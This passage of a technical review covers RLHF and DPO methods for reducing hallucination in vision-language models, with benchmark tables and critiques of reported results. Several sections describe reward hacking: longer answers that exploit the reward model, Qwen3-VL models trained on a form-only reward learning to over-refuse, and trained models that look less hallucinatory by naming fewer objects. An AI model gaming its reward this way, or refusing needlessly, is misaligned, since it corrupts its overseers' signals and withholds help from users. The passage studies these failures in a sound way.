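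Safety preferences were also harder to learn than helpfulness preferences. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of the helpfulness labels correctly, while the cost model predicted only 54.5% of the safety labels correctly, little better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

Win rates against the untreated model can't be converted into attack success rates, and the five test sets were all designed to test safety. Ji and colleagues did not run XSTest or anything similar. Their results show that a model can become safer without becoming less helpful in GPT-4o's judgment, but not how often it refuses harmless requests.

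## LLaVA-RLHF: instruction data, human feedback and size in one family

SPA-VL's preference labels came from GPT-4V, while LLaVA-RLHF learned from comparisons made by people, who looked for hallucinations instead of harm. Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF in 2023 as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They also produced LLaVA-SFT+, the supervised model it starts from. Both come in 7B and 13B versions, so the family can be used to study the effects of instruction data, human feedback and size. Accuracy on questions about images improved most with better instruction data. RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers but left the share containing hallucinations about the same.

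### Instruction data and human comparisons

Sun and colleagues used about 98,000 of LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples for SFT and kept 60,000 for the later stages. They added 122,000 SFT examples from human-annotated datasets: 83,000 yes/no questions (VQA-v2), 16,000 multiple-choice questions (A-OKVQA) and 23,000 captions that link phrases to parts of the picture (Flickr30k). They trained LLaVA-SFT+ on this mixture.

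For the human comparisons, the SFT model wrote new versions of the last reply in 10,000 of the held-back conversations. Crowdworkers judged hallucination first and used helpfulness only to break ties. Their instructions described honesty as giving accurate information and expressing uncertainty without misleading the user. Each pair received a single label covering both criteria, so one reward model had to learn honesty and helpfulness together.

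Such a label doesn't show where in a reply the error is. *RLHF-V* (2024) uses feedback on individual segments and, with only 1,400 preference examples, reports fewer hallucinations than LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF's labels may also contain some avoidable noise, because one of the worked examples for crowdworkers contradicts itself, at least as printed in the paper. It marks one reply about a cat as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation says that this reply gets the position of the paws wrong and that the other reply is accurate.

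### How the model exploited its reward

Sun and colleagues started the reward model from the SFT model and trained it on the 10,000 comparisons. They then used PPO to train the vision-language model on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the opening question from each conversation, because GPT-4's later turns might already contain hallucinations.

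In each PPO step, the vision-language model generates 512 answers and the reward model scores them. A separate value model predicts their scores, and the update makes the tokens of answers that beat the prediction more probable. Over about 500 steps, the reward model scored roughly a quarter of a million answers, although it had been trained on only 10,000 comparisons. The vision-language model therefore had many chances to produce answers that the reward model overrated.

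In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers it scored, because it came from an SFT model that itself described images inaccurately. Answers also grew longer during training, and Sun and colleagues observed that longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations, even though users and automated judges may prefer them. The usual remedy in text-only RLHF is to keep collecting new human comparisons as the model changes. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they gave the reward model better information instead, a method they call Factually Augmented RLHF, or Fact-RLHF.

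For each image, the reward model also receives five human-written captions or, for multiple-choice questions, three written explanations of the right answer. It gets this text both when it is trained on the comparisons and when it scores new answers. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can lower the score even if it cannot interpret the image well. The vision-language model is not given the captions, so it has to get the same information from the image.

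Fact-RLHF also adds two rules that need no learned judgment. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward is

$$R = r_\phi(v, c, q, y) + b(y) + \lambda_q\,\frac{|y|}{896}$$

where $c$ is the extra text, $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and 896 is the maximum length. The term $b(y)$ applies to questions with a known answer and is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect or irrelevant one. (Sun and colleagues call it a correctness penalty, though by these numbers it is a bonus.) The coefficient $\lambda_q$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for requests to describe an image in detail and +2.5 for complex reasoning questions. An answer of 224 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, therefore loses 2.5 points on a general question and 10 points on a detailed description, but gains about 0.6 on a reasoning question. Any answer that breaks off before it is complete loses 8 points.

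### Changing one factor at a time in the 7B model

The table gives the ablation results for the 7B model. MMBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about images. LLaVA-Bench has 90 open-ended instructions, and for each one GPT-4 rates the model's answer and an answer from text-only GPT-4. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of text-only GPT-4's, so it can exceed 100. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6.

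| Training | Added instruction data | Reward model | MMBench | POPE F1 | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | – | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| SFT | yes/no questions | – | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| SFT | multiple choice | – | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| SFT | captions | – | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| SFT | all three | – | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | none | 7B | 40.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 1.4 |
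| RLHF | all three | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | all three | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | all three | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Adding all three datasets raised the MMBench score by 13.4 points and the POPE F1 score by 6.7. F1 understates the improvement on POPE because it barely penalizes a model for answering yes too often. The model without the added data answered yes to 77% of the questions, while LLaVA-SFT+ answered yes to 47%. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 69% to 83%.

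The gain on MMHal-Bench, from 1.3 to 1.8, is less certain. In their detailed results for the benchmark, Sun and colleagues give the original LLaVA-7B a score of 1.55, which matches the average of its scores for the individual question types. If 1.55 is correct, the added data improved the score by only 0.2. They don't explain why the original model's score is 1.3 in one place and 1.55 in the other.

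The rows with a single added dataset show that one benchmark can be misleading. With only the yes/no questions added, the model scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, higher than with all three datasets and almost as high as after Fact-RLHF. But its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because it had learned to give very short answers, and few users would want such a model even if it rarely hallucinates.

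Adding plain RLHF to LLaVA-SFT+ did not change its scores on POPE or MMHal-Bench. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose by 1.5 points with the 7B reward model and by 7.1 with the 13B one. Its MMBench score fell with both, and fell more with the 13B one. The larger reward model thus raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on MMHal-Bench to the model raising its reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

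Only Fact-RLHF improved the MMHal-Bench score, to 2.1. It also recovered most of the MMBench loss. Its F1 score on POPE fell to 81.5, but its average accuracy hardly changed (83.1% before and 82.9% after), so the model probably didn't get worse at recognizing objects. It answered yes less often, 42% of the time instead of 47%, which lowered its F1 score.

The ablation can't show that the captions caused the gain, because Fact-RLHF adds the captions, the correctness bonus and the length term together, and there are no results with only one of them. The length penalty alone might have produced much of the improvement, since the problem with plain RLHF was long answers. The length term also makes the LLaVA-Bench result harder to interpret. After Fact-RLHF, the 7B model's score rose by about 4 points each for conversation and detailed description but by 14.5 for complex reasoning, the one category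 where the reward favoured longer answers.

### Better ratings with as many hallucinations

MMHal-Bench covers eight types of question and twelve object topics, with images from OpenImages, a public photo collection. Sun and colleagues used the original LLaVA-13B to select hard questions. One question is about the color of a fire hydrant's cap, which LLaVA called red although it is yellow. Another is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, although the bread has no jam.

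GPT-4 gives answers without a hallucination 3 to 6 points, depending on how informative they are, and answers with one 0 to 2. The average rating can therefore rise while the number of hallucinations stays the same, as happened after RLHF. The next table gives the results for both model sizes.

| Model | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
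| LLaVA-7B | 38.7 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 1.55 | 76 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 52.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 1.76 | 67 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 51.4 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 2.05 | 68 |
| LLaVA-13B | 47.5 | 84.9 | 77.1 | 1.11 | 84 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 57.5 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 2.43 | 55 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 60.1 | 95.6 | 81.9 | 2.53 | 57 |

After RLHF, the share of answers with a hallucination was one point higher at 7B and two points higher at 13B, a difference of one or two questions. Better instruction data reduced the share by 9 points at 7B and 29 at 13B, though the 13B figure is inflated because the benchmark consists of questions that LLaVA-13B got wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs", but the hallucination rates they report don't support this. A fairer reading is that the answers became more informative while the hallucination rate stayed about the same.

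The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement over other baselines on MMHal-Bench, but LLaVA-RLHF 13B scored 18% higher than the best model from another team, InstructBLIP-13B, which scored 2.14. LLaVA-SFT+ 13B was already ahead of InstructBLIP-13B with 2.43. A model that answered every question uninformatively but without a false claim would score 3, more than any model in the study.

The results by question type look largely like noise, as there are only 12 questions of each type. On questions about objects that are not in the picture, RLHF lowered the 7B model's score by 0.25 and raised the 13B model's by 0.92. On comparisons between objects, it raised the 7B model's score by 1 point and lowered the 13B model's by 0.25.

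Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked the quality of several hallucination benchmarks in *Measuring the Measurers*, using GPT-4o as the judge where one was needed. They ran each test twice on 20 model checkpoints. The two sets of MMHal-Bench scores correlated at 0.88, the lowest of any benchmark they examined. They judged 79% of the MMHal-Bench questions they sampled to be valid, and the scores correlated at 0.75 with human judgments of hallucination. This is weaker than the 94% agreement that Sun and colleagues report, but that figure concerns only whether an answer contains a hallucination. Yan and colleagues think that language models struggle to grade degrees of hallucination consistently. If so, the benchmark's hallucination rate, which RLHF did not improve, is more dependable than its score.

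POPE has a different weakness. Its scores were almost identical when Yan and colleagues repeated the test, but when they reworded the questions to reverse the correct answers, the correlation with the original scores was only 0.36. Researchers still use MMHal-Bench. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), for instance, uses it to test a method for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5.

### Size and image resolution

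On MMBench, RLHF lowered the 7B model's score by 0.7 points and raised the 13B model's by 2.6. Sun and colleagues compare the first result to the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that researchers had seen when applying RLHF to text models. They expect larger models to avoid this loss, citing an "empirical scaling law" of their own models. Two sizes are too few to establish such a law, and 0.7 points is a small change for a single training run. The other benchmarks don't show that RLHF was more effective against hallucination in the larger model. On MMHal-Bench, it raised the score by 0.29 at 7B and by 0.10 at 13B.

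The two models also differ in image resolution. The 13B version takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The 7B version takes images of 256 by 256 according to the paper, but the checkpoint that Sun and colleagues released has 224 in its name. CLIP cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 576 patches at 336 pixels and 256 at 224. The larger model therefore probably gets more than twice as many image vectors.

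Both versions were trained with a reward model built on LLaVA-SFT+ 13B. This reward model was larger than the 7B model and used a higher image resolution, but it matched the 13B model in both respects. Size and resolution are also confounded in the ablation's 7B and 13B reward models, because Sun and colleagues describe raising the two together.

On MMHal-Bench, the larger LLaVA-SFT+ model hallucinated in 55% of answers and the smaller in 67%, but resolution could explain much of that gap. LLaVA-1.5 offers a cleaner test of size because its 7B and 13B versions have the same encoder, resolution and data. On 4,000 open questions by Yan and colleagues, they hallucinated in 57.4% and 55.0% of answers, respectively. The 13B version of InstructBLIP did worse than the 7B, at 66.2% compared with 61.0%. Yan and colleagues conclude that parameter count has only a modest effect on hallucination.

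### Exploited rewards in newer models

Reward exploitation still occurs in current models, including larger ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL at sizes from 2B to 32B to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from automatic rules rather than human feedback, but the underlying problem is the same. A much larger vision-language model judged which answers exploited the reward.

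| Training reward | Exploiting answers at 2B (%) | Exploiting answers at 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6 | 18.3 |
| Form and keywords from a reference answer | 25.5 | 11.9 |
| The same, with a keyword check for visual evidence | 27.7 | 14.1 |

The reward for form alone strongly favoured refusals, and the models learned to refuse too much. Comparing answers with a reference reduced the problem at every size, which supports the idea behind Fact-RLHF that the scorer needs information about the correct answer. Larger models exploited the rewards less, but even at 32B, the judge rated more than half of the answers from the model trained on form alone as worse than those of the SFT model.

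A check for visual evidence made exploitation slightly worse, because a model could pass it by naming objects without looking at the image. When Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model do the checking in a task about charts, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They infer that visual checks help only when they are reliable. But the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison supports this less clearly than they suggest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes guessing from language without using the image as a primary form of reward hacking in vision-language models.

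### Why filtering the data did not help

A good reward model could in principle improve the instruction data directly, without reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues tested this by using their Fact-RLHF reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data and fine-tuning on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the full data. Scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed.

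The LLaVA-RLHF paper offers two explanations for why filtering failed. The reward model may not have been good enough to pick out the bad examples. Or filtering may fail because the model being trained only sees answers to copy and gets no feedback when its own answers contain hallucinations.

The second explanation is part of their argument that imitation teaches a model to speculate. They take this argument from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As The Decoder reports, Schulman's example was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If a text model has already learned the answer, fine-tuning on it teaches the model to answer from what it has learned, but if it hasn't, the same correct example teaches it to produce a name anyway.

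With images, the missing knowledge is whatever the writer could see and the model can't. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the argument in terms of probabilities. Let $h$ be the detail that the model can't make out, and $v$ what it can. A model that imitates the writer perfectly, given only $v$, produces answers with probability

$$P(y \mid v) = \sum_h P(y \mid v, h)\,P(h \mid v)$$

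This is the same as drawing a guess for $h$ and then answering as though the model had seen it. Suppose a hydrant is too blurred for the model to make out the color of its cap, and that 70% of such caps are red and 30% are yellow. The writers could see the caps, so every training answer states a color. The model that minimises the SFT loss will answer "red" 70% of the time and "yellow" 30% of the time, and will never answer that it can't tell.

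Reinforcement learning can change this if the penalty for errors is large enough. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −3 and an expression of uncertainty 0, answering "red" with 70% certainty scores $0.7 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.2$ on average, so the model does better by expressing uncertainty. When the picture is clear and certainty is 95%, answering scores 0.8 on average. The model learns to answer when its certainty is above 75%.

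On this account, correct training answers can cause hallucination, so removing the incorrect ones would help only a little. The benefit of higher image resolution in LLaVA-1.5 is consistent with this, and Liu and colleagues infer from it that models may tolerate a few errors in the training data.

Controlled evidence comes from text models. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples whose facts were new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) changed the target answers for unfamiliar examples, for instance to "I don't know", and this changed how the model responded to other questions it could not answer.

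This last result weakens the case that reinforcement learning is necessary. SFT can teach a model to admit ignorance if the example answers fit what that model knows. For text, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) similarly proposes limiting the facts in the instruction data to those the base model can support. The equivalent for images would be to leave out details that the vision encoder can't resolve, which filtering by a general reward score doesn't do.

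It is also unclear how far LLaVA-RLHF's own reward discourages guessing. The human comparisons discourage it, because an admission of uncertainty should rank above a hallucinated answer. But they record only which answer is better, and Schulman pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings gives a poor signal of how much better. The correctness bonus has the opposite effect. It gives 2 points for a right answer and none for a wrong or irrelevant one, so a wrong guess on the 22,000 yes/no and multiple-choice prompts is not penalized under this rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination persists because most evaluations are graded in much the same way. POPE and MMBench also give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so they could not have shown whether LLaVA-RLHF had become better at recognizing what it can't see.

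## RLHF-V and RLAIF-V: preference training against hallucination

LLaVA-RLHF raised the ratings that GPT-4 gave to the model's answers but did not lower the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Later preference training lowered that share with more precise feedback. For *RLHF-V*, people rewrote the wrong parts of each answer. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with an open model that checks an answer one claim at a time. This method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions with a hallucinated object from 54.5% to 10.5%. However, the trained model also names fewer of the objects that are in the picture, and this caution explains a good part of the improvement.

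### Correcting the wrong segments

Ranking two long answers is hard when each has errors the other avoids. Even with a clear ranking, the answers differ in so many ways that a model can't easily learn which difference mattered. RLHF-V's annotators instead edited a model's answer, changing only the hallucinated segments. The edited version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

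The dataset covers 1,400 prompts. Answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The base model, Muffin, combines the 13B version of Vicuna with the BEiT-3 vision encoder. Muffin also generated the answers that the annotators corrected.

Ordinary DPO gives every token in an answer equal weight. RLHF-V replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average:

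$$\log \pi(y \mid v,q) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid v,q,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid v,q,y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments. Dividing by $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ stops longer answers from scoring higher. With $\gamma = 5$, five corrected tokens in a 60-token answer carry 31% of the weight instead of 8%.

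On Object HalBench, where models describe 300 photographs in detail, 50.5% of Muffin's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 12.2% of RLHF-V's and 13.6% of GPT-4V's. People also labelled the errors in 146 answers to a wider mix of questions. The table gives the percentage of those answers with each kind of error.

| Training | Object | Position | Number | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
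| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Muffin with VQAv2 questions only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| RLHF-V with GPT-4V descriptions | 45.2 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 75.3 |

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, which matches the fall in object errors. The share of answers with any error fell by 26%. Human feedback produced only half of that fall. The rest came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of human-annotated questions about images, which alone reduced that share from 74.7% to 65.1%, mainly by reducing errors about numbers. The human corrections then reduced errors about objects and positions. Giving extra weight to corrected segments made a difference of two percentage points, or three answers out of 146, so its value is uncertain.

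RLHF-V was also less prone to inventing objects that usually belong in a scene. In pictures of living rooms, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for common objects was 41.8%, up from its average of 25.2%, while RLHF-V's was 8.0%, up from 5.5%. The relative increases are closer, at 66% and 45%. The comparison leaves out Muffin, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the corrections.

RLHF-V's data and method helped less when the researchers applied them to a different model, LLaVA, whose hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms.

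### Imitating GPT-4V made the errors worse

GPT-4V's descriptions are more detailed than RLHF-V's. When the researchers fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of answers with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's.

More mentions give a model more chances to be wrong, which seems to explain only part of the increase. If each mention had carried the same independent risk of error as before, the share of answers with an object error would have risen from 21.9% to about 36%. It rose to 45.2%, which suggests that the added details were less reliable than the original ones.

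GPT-4V itself mentions about twice as many objects as RLHF-V, with a similar rate of object errors (22.6%), and processes images at 7.6 times the resolution. *RLHF-V* concludes, in line with Schulman's argument, that example answers should match what the model being trained can perceive. Corrections to the model's own answers meet this condition better than a stronger model's descriptions, because they mostly remove or change claims the model got wrong.

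### RLAIF-V: scoring an answer claim by claim

To build a preference pair, Yu and colleagues first sample several answers to the same prompt from the model they are training. The answers differ only through random sampling, so they share a style, and what distinguishes them is mainly their content. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model then answers each question. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, the score is

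$$S(y) = -\left|\{c \in C(y) : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}\right|$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no". The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one.

This rule subtracts a point for each wrong claim but adds none for correct ones. A description with two wrong claims out of eight scores −2. Another with one wrong claim out of three scores −1 and is preferred, although a larger share of its claims is wrong. Yu and colleagues drop some pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, but an answer can still score higher by making fewer claims in the same number of words.

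Training ran for four rounds of DPO. Each round used 4,000 instructions and new answers from the latest version of the model, so the feedback reflected the model's current mistakes. LLaVA-NeXT, a 34B model, judged the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a second experiment, the 12B model OmniLMM judged its own answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Model | Object HalBench | Human-labelled answers | MMHal-Bench |
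|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| The same, RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| The same, RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 |

The effect is largest on Object HalBench, which counts only hallucinated common objects in long descriptions. In the human-labelled evaluation, which covers all kinds of error, nearly half of the 7B model's answers still contained a hallucination. The model's score on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose slightly, from 33.3% to 35.4%.

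Splitting the answers into claims made the judge much more reliable. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences, compared with 66.7% when the same kind of open model rated whole answers. Training on the whole-answer ratings left the hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 53.1%, while training on the same amount of claim-by-claim data brought it down to 20.6%. Training on preferences from GPT-4V resulted in a rate of 37.9%.

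Yu and colleagues also compared AI feedback with RLHF-V's human corrections, using the same prompts to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training on the human data gave a hallucination rate of 28.5% on Object HalBench, compared with 10.1% for RLAIF-V's data. When they kept RLAIF-V's method but used the human-written answers as the preferred ones, the rate was 25.7%. The human answers were accurate, so the quality of the judgment can't explain the higher rate. More likely, pairs work best when both answers come from the model being trained, which would also explain why RLHF-V's corrections helped LLaVA so little.

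### Fewer errors, but fewer objects

A model can avoid hallucinations by mentioning less in its descriptions. Lee (2026) measured this in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, using four released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that had preference training. CHAIR-DPO uses a reward based on the CHAIR metric, CSR has the model score its own answers with help from CLIP, and HA-DPO uses rejected answers with hallucinations added. F1 in the table is calculated on the objects named in the captions, not on yes/no answers.

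| Model | Hallucinated share of object mentions (%) | Real objects named (%) | Object types per caption | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 76.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 78.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 76.5 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75.7 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 77.3 |

None of the four improved F1 significantly. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's (93 words against 90) but named one fewer type of object. A score that only counts errors would encourage this, though CHAIR-DPO and CSR score answers differently and lost even more coverage.

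To find out how much of the gain comes from saying less, Lee made the untrained model stop earlier. A constant added to the score of the end-of-text token at every step makes the model finish sooner, and Lee raised it until the model named the same share of real objects as the preference-trained one. The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

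where $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the full reduction in the hallucination rate and $\Delta_S$ is the reduction that remains at equal coverage. For RLAIF-V these are 10.99 and 4.25 points, so $s$ is 61%. It is 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs the three figures were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a stable estimate.

RLAIF-V therefore made the model about four to five points more accurate at equal coverage, but early stopping, which requires no training, reproduced more than half of its measured gain on these photographs. On AMBER, another set of images, RLAIF-V lost little coverage, and early stopping reproduced only 20% of its gain.

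The trained models mention few of the lost objects even when they write longer captions. Lee used the same method in reverse to lengthen their captions, but this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage because almost all the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same picture named about half of the missing object types.

### Preference training that ignores the image

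DPO compares two answers about the same image, so a model can learn to tell them apart from their text alone. If the rejected descriptions often mention forks, training can lower the loss by making "fork" less probable whether or not the image shows one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *mDPO* by training Bunny, a 3B vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images did slightly better if anything. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so it could miss a small benefit from the images, but it should have shown a large one.

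Their remedy adds two terms to the DPO loss. One keeps the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v',q)}\right)$$

The image $v'$ is a small random crop of the original $v$ and lacks much of its content. Because the text is the same on both sides, the model can reduce this loss only by using the image. The other term is an anchor:

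$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,q)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, this penalizes the model for giving the preferred answer less probability than the reference model does, which ordinary DPO allows.

| Model | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) | Objects covered on AMBER (%) |
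|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 58 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| The same, DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| The same, mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| The same, mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

The new loss reduced hallucination more than DPO in both models. Wang and colleagues describe the drop in coverage as minor, but Bunny lost eight points, so some of its improvement may come from less complete descriptions. LLaVA's coverage didn't fall, so its result is better evidence that the image term works. Most of Bunny's gain came from that term, since the anchor alone lowered the MMHal-Bench rate only from 56% to 53%. Bunny also became better at rejecting false premises. On MMHal-Bench's questions about things that are not in the picture, it scored an average of 4.17 out of 6, compared with 1.50 after DPO, though there are only 12 such questions.

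*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out a flaw in the image term. The constant $Z$ cancels in DPO only when both answers share one image. With two different images, a remainder is left over:

$$\beta\log Z(v,q) - \beta\log Z(v',q)$$

The loss omits this term, which varies between training examples and so shifts the point at which a pair counts as correctly ordered. In theory, this omission limits how well the method can work, but it doesn't undo the improvements that Wang and colleagues measured.

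Work from 2026 suggests that the underlying problem persists. Wu, Wang and He (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, report that models often fail to distinguish an image from a version without its critical content, and they also add preferences between images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave a model two contradictory passages, one as text and one as a picture of text. Before training, the model strongly favoured whichever came last. After DPO on 1,834 pairs that rewarded it for rejecting a false passage in a picture, the model followed misleading pictures less often, but when the text came last it favoured the text even more than before. It had apparently learned to distrust pictures in general rather than to weigh the two sources.

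### Whether truthfulness training spreads

MultiTrust-X, the benchmark that also evaluates VLGuard and SPA-VL, tests whether RLAIF-V does more than reduce hallucination. On the benchmark's basic perception task, RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 66.9 to 74.6. The next table gives some of the broader scores, where higher is better. VCD reduces hallucination while the model is answering, by comparing the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted one.

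| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent truthfulness | 54.06 | 52.64 | 50.44 |
| Truthfulness under misleading input | 48.41 | 39.75 | 38.40 |
| Robustness to adversarial images | 28.45 | 29.75 | 37.32 |
| Avoiding toxic output | 58.02 | 57.59 | 62.19 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 37.37 | 28.53 | 56.39 |
| Avoiding privacy leaks | 26.78 | 26.82 | 64.82 |
| Average of all ten scores | 48.45 | 45.53 | 55.36 |

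In MultiTrust-X's results, RLAIF-V's jailbreak resistance is 19 points higher than the untreated model's. Yet the paper concludes that resistance to harmful content "shows no significant enhancement" after training against hallucination. It draws this conclusion about RLAIF-V and VCD together, but the results support it only for VCD.

RLAIF-V's true gain in jailbreak score is probably larger than 19 points, because the baseline is mismatched, as it is in the VLGuard and SPA-VL comparisons. The untreated model's comparable score is the same as VCD's, so VCD apparently changed nothing, while RLAIF-V gained about 28 points but still scores far below VLGuard. The mismatch probably also explains most of RLAIF-V's apparent ten-point loss under misleading input, where it scores only 1.4 points below VCD.

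So training against hallucination also improved this model's results on jailbreaks and privacy, though nobody has established why. The jailbreak and privacy tasks largely reward refusal, so a model that had become more hesitant in general would do better on both. The benefit didn't extend to every kind of truthfulness. Perception improved, but the broader score for inherent truthfulness was two points below VCD's.

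### MM-RLHF: human feedback on many tasks

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected far more human feedback than the earlier projects. More than 50 annotators spent two months comparing answers to 30,000 prompts, which produced 120,000 pairs. They rated helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics separately, gave an overall ranking and explained their choices. Questions that called for long answers took them over eight minutes each on average.

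The explanations helped to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. Zhang and colleagues then used its scores to adjust DPO. If $m$ is the difference in score between the two answers, the usual constant $\beta$ becomes

$$\beta(m) = \beta_0\left[1 + w\left(1 - e^{-km}\right)\right]$$

so a pair with a clear winner affects training more than a close one, up to a limit set by $w$. The constant $k$ determines how quickly the limit is approached.

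In one study, GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing answers. The 96.7% agreement in RLAIF-V is consistent with this because the judge there had to check only one short claim at a time.

The table gives results before and after training for three models from 2024, in percent except for the MMHal-Bench score.

| Measure | InternVL2-1B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
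| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 3.02 → 3.10 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 3.22 → 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 55.2 → 55.4 | 49.0 → 46.3 | 38.5 → 38.5 |
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 38.7 → 37.0 | 42.7 → 42.3 | 44.0 → 41.7 |
| Successful text-and-image jailbreaks | 43.2 → 43.2 | 42.2 → 27.7 | 41.2 → 8.3 |
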